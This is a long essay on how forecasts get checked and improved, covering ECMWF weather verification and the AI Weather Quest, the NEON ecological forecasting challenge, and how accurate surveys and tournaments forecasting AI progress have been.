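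ECMWF publishes a yearly evaluation built around two primary and four supplementary headline scores, which its advisory committee endorsed in 2010. Its *Verification of other centres (upper air)* also shows ECMWF's results beside those of its competitors.

Before adopting a new version of its model, ECMWF runs it on the same dates as the current version and compares the scores. Improvements in these tests did not always show up later in the published record. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) found that the main score for the northern hemisphere barely changed for more than three years after 2009, although ECMWF had introduced several new versions that had each done better in testing.

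Either the tests had exaggerated the gains or the weather had become harder to predict. To find out, Thorpe and colleagues looked at forecasts from ERA-Interim, an older system that ECMWF had kept unchanged. Between mid-2011 and mid-2012 its scores fell while those of the current model stayed level. The new versions had improved the model, but less predictable weather had offset the improvement in its scores. AI forecasters could separate improvements in their methods from changes in difficulty by continuing to run an old method unchanged beside the new one.

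### A day per decade, and what caused it

Over the long run the scores did rise. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead gained about one day of lead time per decade from 1981 onwards, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Their measure is the anomaly correlation for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up, outside the tropics. This height traces the large patterns that steer the weather. The correlation is

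r = Σw(f − f̄)(a − ā) / √[Σw(f − f̄)² × Σw(a − ā)²]

Here f is the forecast minus the climatology at a grid point, a is the analysis minus the climatology, and f̄ and ā are their averages over the area. The weight w shrinks towards the poles, where grid points lie closer together. Values above 60% indicate a useful forecast, and values above 80% a very accurate one.

A forecast that got every pattern right but at half its true strength would still have a perfect correlation, which is one reason WMO also requires centres to report the size of their errors. The score also gives little direct information about how well rain is forecast in a particular town. In Dallavalle and Dagostaro's American record, computer guidance for temperature and rain gained roughly a day of lead time in ten years, while the public forecasts from local offices took about twenty years to gain as much. The local forecasts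 were more accurate at the start and generally remained slightly ahead.

Explanations of the gain in forecast skill usually don't list verification as a separate cause. In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) name a better model, better data assimilation and more observations as the three main factors. Computing power also mattered. According to Bauer and colleagues, it grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a millionfold in thirty years. They consider the contributions hard to separate. A model with better physics agrees more closely with observations, which improves the assimilation, and better assimilation lets the centre use more observations.

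Forecasts for the southern hemisphere show most clearly what satellites contributed. The south has more ocean and fewer ground stations than the north, and its forecasts used to be clearly worse. After 1999 they became almost as good, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to new assimilation methods that made better use of satellite data. ECMWF had scored forecasts for both hemispheres all along, so checking cannot explain why the southern ones caught up.

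Checking can show where to look for an improvement. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. They learned which missing observations would have helped most by rerunning the forecast with that region held close to its analysed state, which cut the error over Europe by about half.

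Scores at several lead times can also reveal a problem that a single score would miss. *Some Aspects of the Improvement in Skill of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes a period when ECMWF's errors in the first days had shrunk, but forecasts further ahead had improved less than expected because the improving model was amplifying the errors that remained.

In August 1973 the US service began using its stored records to correct its temperature guidance. The corrections relied on statistical relationships between past model output and the weather that followed, so they required records of both. Errors dropped visibly, especially for daytime highs in the colder half of the year.

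Every major weather service that had satellites and supercomputers also checked its forecasts, so there is no comparison group for calculating how much of the day-per-decade improvement in forecasts came from verification. Verification probably contributed little on its own but a good deal in combination with the other advances. New physics and new instruments provided possible improvements, and the centres used scores to find out which ones worked. AI forecasters who copied only the scoring would therefore have no reason to expect a similar rate of progress.

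### What the archive made possible

Decades of consistent records later allowed researchers to build weather models that learn from past weather instead of solving equations of physics. Researchers train many of these models on ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF fed old observations through one modern assimilation system to produce a global record from 1940 to the present. ECMWF's original analyses would be less suitable, because its method of producing them changed whenever it changed its model. Researchers can also agree to leave certain years out of training and test all their models on those years.

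Beyond about two weeks, small errors in the starting state grow so large that both physical and machine-learned models often do worse than climatology. In 2021 WMO ran a challenge for forecasts three to six weeks ahead, but progress was modest, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). ECMWF followed it in August 2025 with the AI Weather Quest, a standing challenge in which teams submit global forecasts every week for days 19–25 and 26–32.

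Entrants forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation. For each place, they divide their probability among five ranges, each of which has historically occurred a fifth of the time. The baseline defined in ECMWF's *Evaluation System* gives each range 20%. ECMWF updates the leaderboard every Friday.

In the Quest's first six months, 42 teams took part. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 12% of them came from meteorological institutions. The leading entry, MicroDuet, came from Microsoft and several universities. It corrects ECMWF's physical forecast with machine learning, using past forecasts and observations. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that MicroDuet ranked first for every variable and both lead times from September to November 2025, ahead of 34 teams and the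 physical models of six forecasting centres. Two of the paper's authors help to run the Quest, but ECMWF publishes the submitted forecasts and its scoring scripts, so outsiders can recompute the ranking.

For precipitation, MicroDuet's skill was only 0.06 to 0.07, but that was two to three times the skill of a combination of the six centres' models. Each of the six on its own did worse than climatology. Talib and colleagues found that MicroDuet significantly outperformed ECMWF's physical model on all variables over the first two periods, whereas the best purely data-driven model did so consistently only for precipitation. So after half a year, the most successful use of machine learning was to correct a physical forecast.

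Guan and colleagues also tested their method on extreme weather. In week-three forecasts for 2016–2024, it improved the skill for extreme heat by 51% over ECMWF's corrected forecasts, which had a skill of 0.07. For floods, they report improvements of 76–92% over the uncorrected forecasts, but they scored only areas around floods that had happened. This favours forecasts that lean towards heavy rain, as Lerch and colleagues' extremist did. The effect is limited because each area spans 20 degrees of latitude and longitude and so includes many places without extreme rain.

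MicroDuet led again from December to February. For March to May, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists presentations by three other top scorers, with a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University first. By October 2026, the administration's FuXi-S2S was the highest-scoring of the largely data-driven systems, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*.

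The Quest also offers a small test of whether regular scoring makes forecasters better. Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first period and seven did in the second, and Talib and colleagues took this as a sign that teams were refining their systems. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to new entrants. The number of skilful models grew as new ones joined, but it stayed fairly stable among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. Skill was also especially high during an El Niño-related event and several heatwaves, when the weather may have been easier to predict.

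Most established entrants did not visibly improve despite receiving weekly scores, though one year is short and the baseline at this range is hard to beat. So far, the Quest has mainly helped by attracting and identifying better methods. ECMWF (2026) has decided to continue it as a long-term framework. In the second year, ECMWF will release forecasts as soon as each submission window closes, instead of after 13 weeks, and add targets such as the number of tropical storm days.

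### Conditions that weather forecasters enjoy

Meteorologists knew the main equations of the atmosphere before they had computers to solve them. When a forecast fails, they can look for the cause in the estimate of the starting state, in the numerical approximations or in how the model represents processes too small for its grid, such as individual clouds. A correction to any of these will probably still improve forecasts next year.

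They also get results quickly. A centre that forecasts twice a day completes about 730 rounds a year. A quarterly AI challenge would need more than 180 years to complete that many. Consecutive days have similar weather, so the rounds are not independent, but forecasters still see many different situations within a few seasons.

Routine weather forecasting and checking depend on governments that pay for satellites and supercomputers and share their observations. No country could measure the whole atmosphere alone, and a storm over one country may start over another, so each gains from sharing its data. AI companies have weaker reasons to share measurements that could help a competitor.

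The public can tell when a weather forecast was wrong. Farmers and airlines lose money on a bad forecast within days and know whom to blame. Cressman's memo came from a service that worried about how much error its users would tolerate. The national verification programme began the following year and was meant to measure the quality of the forecasts those users received.

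## How ecologists set up a standing forecasting challenge

Ecologists had few of these advantages when some of them decided to copy the weather services. They lacked governing equations for most ecosystems, and most of their forecasts described the effects of climate change many decades ahead. Dietze and colleagues argued in 2018 that such forecasts were of little use to people who set harvest quotas every year. The forecasts also provided no timely feedback.

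Dietze and colleagues wanted ecologists to start forecasting immediately. Many ecologists thought their models weren't ready, because living systems seemed too complex and a model had to work very well before anyone applied it. Dietze and colleagues expected the early forecasts to be poor and suggested labelling them "experimental", but they thought any forecast that is better than chance can improve a decision if its uncertainty is stated honestly. Forecasting is also a stricter test of a theory than fitting a model to existing data, because a modeller who has already seen the data may unknowingly tune the model to quirks in the data.

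They said learning by doing was the fastest way to advance the science. Their evidence came from weather forecasting and from research on feedback in other fields, because ecology had hardly any. Some groups already issued regular forecasts, such as daily ones for algal blooms, weekly ones for influenza and annual ones for waterfowl. But nobody had tracked these efforts together, and too few groups archived their forecasts, stated their uncertainty or routinely checked the results for anyone to measure whether the forecasts had improved. This was partly why they recommended public archives.

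### Four demands on the data

Dietze and colleagues asked for repeated, interoperable measurements that are available quickly and come with error estimates. Repetition gives forecasters more chances to correct a model, but a programme that measures more often can usually cover fewer places. One compromise is to measure a few sites or variables frequently and the rest rarely. Interoperable data can be combined easily because their collectors use the same names, units and file formats and keep the series consistent when they replace an instrument. Disputes about who controls the data can prevent people from combining them even when the software works.

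Latency was a serious problem for lake research, where high-frequency measurements typically took two to five years to appear in publications. Some researchers held data back because they feared losing credit, and others because they hadn't finished checking the data. Dietze and colleagues proposed proper attribution to address the concern about credit. For unchecked data, they proposed releasing a clearly labelled provisional version quickly and the final version later.

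Forecasters need the error estimates to judge a forecast and to make the next one. If a sensor may read half a degree too high, nobody can tell whether a forecast that misses by half a degree was wrong. An understated error also distorts data assimilation. Suppose a model forecasts a lake temperature of 20°C, a sensor reads 22°C, and each has a typical error of 1°C. The best estimate is 21°C, with a typical error of about 0.7°C. If the data provider reports a sensor error of only 0.5°C, the calculation gives the reading four times the weight of the forecast. The estimate becomes 21.6°C, with a stated error of 0.45°C and a real one of about 0.8°C. The next forecast then starts from a less accurate estimate whose error is understated.

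### How the challenge works

NEON came close to meeting these demands. It takes standardised measurements with reported uncertainties at 81 sites and plans to continue for 30 years. More than 200 people attended a virtual conference in May 2020 and chose five themes for a forecasting challenge. According to Thomas and colleagues, they looked for themes that used NEON's data, raised open scientific questions and might help people manage natural resources. A small team then wrote the rules for each theme, including when forecasts are due and how far ahead they extend. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *EFI RCN NEON Ecological Forecast Challenge* lists the targets:

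| Theme | Targets | Time step |
|---|---|---|
| Lakes, rivers and streams | Water temperature, dissolved oxygen, chlorophyll | Daily |
| Land–air exchange | Net carbon dioxide exchange, evapotranspiration | Half-hourly and daily |
| Plants | Greenness and redness in camera images | Daily |
| Ticks | Number of young lone star ticks | Weekly |
| Beetles | Abundance and number of species | Weekly |

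The organisers turn raw measurements into targets. For lake temperature, they take half-hourly sensor readings from the top metre of water, remove faulty or implausible values and average the rest by day. They publish the updated series every day at a fixed web address, so everyone can train models on the same series that the organisers will later use for scoring.

Suppose that on 1 July a team forecasts one lake's temperature for each of the next 30 days. Its program downloads the lake's readings up to about 28 June, because the data arrive two to three days late. It also downloads 31 versions of the US weather service's forecast, which differ slightly to represent uncertainty about the weather. The program runs a lake model once with each version and submits the 31 temperature series in a standard file. A team can instead submit a mean and a standard deviation for each day. The reading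 for 2 July arrives on the 4th or 5th, and the system automatically scores the first forecast day. The last score arrives in early August. By then, a team that forecasts daily has submitted more than 30 further forecasts, but it could start learning from its errors after the first week.

Dietze, Thomas and colleagues published the file standard in 2023 as *A community convention for ecological forecasting*. It covers the forecasts and the metadata describing how a team produced them. Because every file has the same structure, software can check, score and catalogue new entries automatically. All the forecasts and scores are public.

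The organisers supply the weather forecasts partly to make the comparison fair. If each team found its own, a good lake model might score below a worse one that had better weather data. But an error in the shared forecasts can affect every team. In 2023 the organisers' software joined two parts of the weather forecast incorrectly, which made the range of weather predicted for 16 days ahead too narrow. Olsson and colleagues therefore left day 16 out of their analysis for every team.

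Teams whose automatic systems fail may submit missed forecasts later if they use only data that was available on the original date. This keeps a broken server from ruining a team's record, but the organisers have to trust that nobody looked at the outcome.

### A year of lake forecasts

Olsson and colleagues analysed the lake forecasts for 2023, the first full year with enough entries for a thorough comparison. Participants used 28 models to submit 100,475 forecasts for seven lakes, with each forecast consisting of one model's predictions of one variable in one lake for the next 30 days. About 63% of the forecasts were for water temperature and the rest were for dissolved oxygen. The analysis omitted chlorophyll because of problems with data quality. This was a significant loss because researchers use chlorophyll to estimate the amount of algae, and harmful algal blooms are one of the main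 things water managers want to predict.

The main baseline was the average for the same day of the year in earlier years. For water temperature, 10 of the 29 models beat it, and for oxygen, 6 of 15 did. Both totals include the organisers' no-change forecast. The best temperature model improved the average CRPS by 0.22°C. The oxygen models that beat the baseline improved it by only 0.01 to 0.08 milligrams per litre.

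The results for temperature differed by type of model:

| Type of model | Submitted | Beat the day-of-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based (simulates the physics of the lake) | 8 | 4 |
| Machine learning | 3 | 3 |
| Combination of several models | 4 | 2 |
| Statistical and time-series | 13 | 1 |

The top three models were all process-based. Three machine-learning models are too few to show that machine learning generally succeeds, but those three also beat the baseline for oxygen, for which nobody submitted a process-based model.

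Most of the ten successful temperature models lost their advantage at longer lead times, and on average they no longer beat the day-of-year average at 15 to 25 days. Nine of the ten used air temperature forecasts, which become much less accurate after about ten days. Ten of the unsuccessful models also used these forecasts, so using them was not enough to make a model successful. A process-based model called FLARE-GLM was the most accurate for the first 16 days, but a machine-learning model that was second-worst of the ten in the first four days was the best at day 30.

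The no-change forecast was a stronger baseline than the day-of-year average for the first three days and a weaker one after that. Only XGBoost, a machine-learning model, beat both baselines at every lead time. A single average over 30 days would not show these differences.

Many of the unsuccessful models gave forecast ranges that were too narrow. They typically allowed for uncertainty about the weather but not for errors in the lake model, its settings or the starting temperature. Six of the ten successful models allowed for all of these and for measurement error. Some models gave ranges that were too wide. The 80% ranges from the two successful combinations of models contained 91.5% and 96.2% of the observations. Combinations have often done best in other forecasting competitions, but here the individual models' ranges were already too wide, and combining them widened the ranges further.

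Skill was highest at two lakes in North Dakota, where the water was much warmer in 2023 than in previous years, especially in May and June. The baseline, a day-of-year average, did badly there and was easy to beat. It was also fairly weak in general, because the organisers had only about three to seven years of data from each lake. A good score may partly reflect how well a model handled one warm spring.

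The number of independent tests is also far smaller than 100,475, because two forecasts issued on consecutive days cover 29 of the same days and neighbouring lakes have similar weather. The comparison is good evidence that some methods were much better than others in 2023, but weaker evidence about how the leading models rank, which another year's weather might change.

Everyone who wrote the paper contributed forecasts, and some of them also ran the challenge. The leading models included several versions of FLARE, a system that some of the organisers had used in earlier research on NEON's lakes. The organisers also chose the targets, the main baseline and the rules for inclusion, so readers might reasonably worry about bias. The public archive reduces this worry because anyone can score the same forecasts differently.

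### Forecasting the spring

In the plant theme's first round, teams predicted how green the trees would be each day of spring at eight deciduous broadleaf forest sites. Fixed cameras photographed the canopy, and the target was the proportion of green in the images. *Predicting Spring Phenology in Deciduous Broadleaf Forests* (Wheeler, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) analysed 192,536 predictions from 18 models, including two baselines. Models based on the average greenness for each day of the year had the highest skill over the whole round.

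Song, Bhat and colleagues (2024) entered a model that learned from weather and past greenness. They report that it was the best of its type, but several simpler models beat it. An ecologist who had tested such a model only on past data might never have discovered this.

Forecasts were more accurate at short lead times, at sites that turned green early and near the beginning of the greening period. According to Wheeler's summary, *New Paper on Spring Phenology Forecast Challenge* (2024), the least accurate were those submitted just before the buds opened. Greenness rises steeply at that point, so an error of a few days in the date of budburst causes a large error in greenness. People interested in the arrival of spring would also most want a forecast then. AI forecasters could face a similar problem if their methods work well during steady progress but fail just before a sudden jump.

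### Evidence of improvement and use

The two analyses show that a standing challenge can rank methods and measure how far ahead a quantity is predictable. They don't show whether participants became better forecasters, because each covers a single year or season. Comparing skill across years would only show this if someone also kept an old model running unchanged, as ECMWF did. Otherwise, a warm year that weakened the baseline could be mistaken for an improvement in forecasting.

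The lake results offer some evidence for one part of the forecast-and-verify cycle. Participants ran three lake models, GLM, GOTM and Simstrat, with and without data assimilation, which regularly corrects the starting temperature with new readings. FLARE-GLM ranked first with assimilation and second without it, and FLARE-GOTM ranked third and eighth. Neither version of Simstrat was among the ten models that beat the baseline. Assimilation therefore seems to have helped the two better models, but Dietze and colleagues hoped for a different kind of learning, in which the model itself is improved after its forecasts are scored.

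The challenge has improved NEON's data. Its organisers reported the problems they found to NEON, and according to the Ecological Forecasting Initiative (2025), NEON responded by reducing latency, expanding its data products and correcting anomalous values. Maintainers of AI benchmarks and incident databases might benefit in the same way from users who download every update and notice when something looks wrong.

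There is little evidence that managers have used the challenge's forecasts. Nobody actively manages the seven lakes, so even a perfect temperature forecast would have informed few decisions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that NEON could use such forecasts to decide when to remove its buoys before the water freezes. Outside the challenge, managers of drinking-water reservoirs use FLARE, one of the challenge's methods, to improve water quality, as Dietze, White and colleagues (2024) report in *Near-term ecological forecasting for climate change action*. This doesn't show that the challenge led anyone to adopt it.

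At meetings between 2020 and 2022, representatives of US federal agencies concluded that the main obstacles were producing routine forecasts efficiently and communicating them to users. Solving these problems may help managers more than making models more accurate. Zwart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *How to accelerate advances in ecological forecasting*, add that many forecasting projects are one-off efforts and that the field often fails to meet society's needs. A challenge can help with routine production because others can reuse its software, but communication takes separate work with the people who make the decisions.

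### Participants and money

The trial round in 2021 attracted 54 teams and 2,516 submissions. By the end of 2024, 198 teams had taken part, 34 more than a year earlier. The later growth in forecasts is a poor measure of interest, because an automated program can keep submitting every day after its author has stopped working on it. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *EFI Year in Review* (2026) reports 93 million pairs of forecasts and observations, a figure with the same problem.

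Much of the challenge's value has been educational. NEON's *Building a Forecasting Community* (2022) describes two undergraduates who worked with a doctoral student to forecast oxygen in a lake from air pressure. After six months of training, they produced a working forecast that did about as well as a simple baseline. Nick Clark, an experienced researcher who was new to forecasting, predicted tick numbers from past counts alone. His model worked reasonably well where numbers were stable but "failed spectacularly" at other sites, and Clark learned from those failures where it needed more information.

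The organisers' choices also influenced what people forecast. Their lake workshops, which more than 300 people attended, used water temperature as the example, and 14 of the 28 models predicted only temperature. Olsson and colleagues think participants found it easier to adapt the example code than to write their own for oxygen. Temperature was also easier to predict, because its physical causes are well understood and the organisers supplied the necessary weather data. An open challenge may therefore produce mostly forecasts of convenient quantities rather than important ones, unless the organisers support work on the harder targets.

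In late 2026 the challenge was still accepting forecasts in all five themes. NEON staff helped teach a workshop on beetle forecasts in Toronto that August (Fields Institute, *Workshop Session 2*, 2026). The Ecological Forecasting Initiative now lists four other open challenges, covering algae in rivers, reservoirs in Virginia, recovery after wildfires, and shrubs, rabbits and dung beetles in a Spanish national park. These reuse software from the original challenge.

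The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsors the challenge and also pays for NEON, so both the forecasts and the observations depend heavily on one funder. NEON reviews its activities with the NSF every year (NEON, 2026). The Ecological Forecasting Initiative has since found a nonprofit to act as its fiscal sponsor and has begun to ask for donations. Dietze and colleagues warned in 2018 that research agencies may pay to develop a forecasting system but be forbidden to pay for its routine operation. This is a particular problem for a standing challenge, because researchers can't compare many years of forecasts unless someone pays to keep collecting and scoring them.

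## How accurate short-range AI forecasts have been

The record of short-range AI forecasts consists of a handful of surveys, tournaments and personal scorecards in which people made dated predictions and someone later checked them. It is nothing like the ecologists' daily archive. The people, questions and years differ too much to pool the results, but some errors recur.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

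Around New Year 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. It received 421 responses, mostly from readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Epoch AI analysed them together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The main results were:

| Target | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
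| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
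| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the starting values were soon out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the SWE-Bench Verified record to 71.7% and the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement, when reaching 40% on FrontierMath required less than a doubling in a year. The median combines their answers with the earlier ones, so its near-perfect forecast is partly due to how many people had the chance to see the o3 results first.

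Even against the records after o3, the median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on six of the seven targets. On Cybench it was 20 points off, while a no-change forecast would have been 47 points off. The no-change forecast was closer only on public concern, which hardly changed.

The match between forecast and outcome on RE-Bench is less exact than it looks. The outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher had they been tested. A few respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the problems allow, apparently without checking the limit.

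Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their answers. Some had called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents predicted too high a score. They argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling, which they put near 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and can't fully explain why the record stopped at 81%, which may have been due to chance.

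Revenue forecasts were further off, partly because of latency in the data. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the $4.7 billion starting point that AI Digest supplied used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that total, their median would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from growth that few people expected. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the corrected starting point.

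AI Digest also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of these, persuasion, from its framework during the year, and the other three levels all rose. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help an expert invent a new kind of weapons threat. But under OpenAI's rules, the level also rose if a model meaningfully helped people who had basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

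The participants were not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That half scored about the same as respondents who expected this later, even though progress that year was rapid.

### What people forecast for 2026

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the survey lists questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies. The questions refer to the end of 2026, so the forecasts don't have final scores yet. The announcement came out before the survey closed and contains no median forecasts, but a prediction market gives some idea of what people expected on one question.

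Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* copies the survey's question about METR. Whenever a model sets a record time horizon, the organisers fit a line to the logarithm of all the records from the preceding 12 months, and its slope gives the doubling time. Early in 2026, the middle of the market's distribution was between 3.5 and 4 months. One trader calculated that the records up to then gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so this was practically a no-change forecast. Traders put only an 18% chance on a doubling time of less than three months.

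That may turn out too cautious. The record stood at 4 hours 49 minutes in January. If it passes 100 hours by December, as Cotra predicted in March, it will have doubled about every 2.7 months. The official doubling time comes from a fitted line and could differ.

Revenue forecasts also look low again. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue in December, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's median may well be too low, but the outcome could easily fall between her 20th and 80th percentiles.

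### Tournaments from 2021 and 2022

Earlier forecasters had missed by much more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. About 70% of their closing forecasts were better than a maximally uncertain one. Their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about numbers, possibly because AI questions are harder.

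The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy and the others superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

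| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results that the superforecasters thought unlikely all came from the same unexpected improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, therefore overstates how wrong the superforecasters were.

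The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the superforecasters' median was again closer. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

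The organisers also checked whether short-run forecasting accuracy was correlated with views about long-range risks, including AI, and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use quarterly AI forecasts to decide whose view of the next decades to trust. The evidence is weak, though, because a score based on 38 mixed questions is a noisy measure of how well somebody forecasts AI, which makes any real correlation harder to detect. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

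### A panel that forecasts every month

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people in monthly waves. The panel is due to run for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. It began with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

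The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in their forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast can therefore be badly wrong even when some panellists are nearly right.

In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for 2030.

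But a commenter on that post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to two. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval around five correct answers runs from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score on any edition of the problem set, so one lucky result raises the outcome permanently. Todd, who sits on the panel, gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The panel's median was too low by either figure, though the size of the miss is uncertain.

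The eighth wave began on 20 April 2026, when the longest METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. This measure is stricter than the 50% version and gives much shorter times. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, the record had risen more than four-fifths of the way to the median expert forecast.

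Todd compares several other forecasts with results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that before August. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, a panellist, chose these examples after the results were in, so they may include more surprises than a full list would. The institute has commented on individual questions, and hopes to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

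LEAP runs monthly, but it resembles a forecast-and-verify cycle less than that schedule suggests, because each wave mostly covers new subjects. The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Superforecasters had raised their answers by 0.39 on a ten-level scale and experts had raised theirs by 0.20, but nobody can check these forecasts for more than a decade.

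Many questions in the later waves are also difficult to score because their forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses. For the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of $25 billion in US cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The losses will be known in 2027, but strictly speaking nobody can tell which forecast to score until 2030. Panellists could learn sooner from at least one question in the tenth wave, which ran in June and July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median estimate that US chatbot users would want about $450 in 2026 to give up AI for a month.

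### Scorecards without probabilities or baselines

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has one of the longest public forecasting records. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It gives a reason for every grade and never edits the original wording of a prediction.

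However, the tally isn't enough to judge how good the forecasts were, because they didn't include probabilities. With partial hits counted as misses, 33 of the 69 predictions came true. If the authors gave each prediction a 50% chance, their calibration was excellent and their Brier score is 0.25. If they were 90% sure of each one, they were badly overconfident and their Brier score is 0.43.

The missing baseline matters as much. Again counting partial hits as misses, someone who bet against every prediction would have been right 36 times, more often than the authors. Finley's critics made the same point about his tornado forecasts. The authors reasonably argue that many of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and that predicting nothing unusual would be uninformative. Getting nearly half of them right is impressive if such events normally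 happen one time in ten, but nobody wrote down beforehand how likely each one seemed.

A hit-or-miss grade also loses information about timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. If they had spread their probability over several years, they would have received some credit for the later result.

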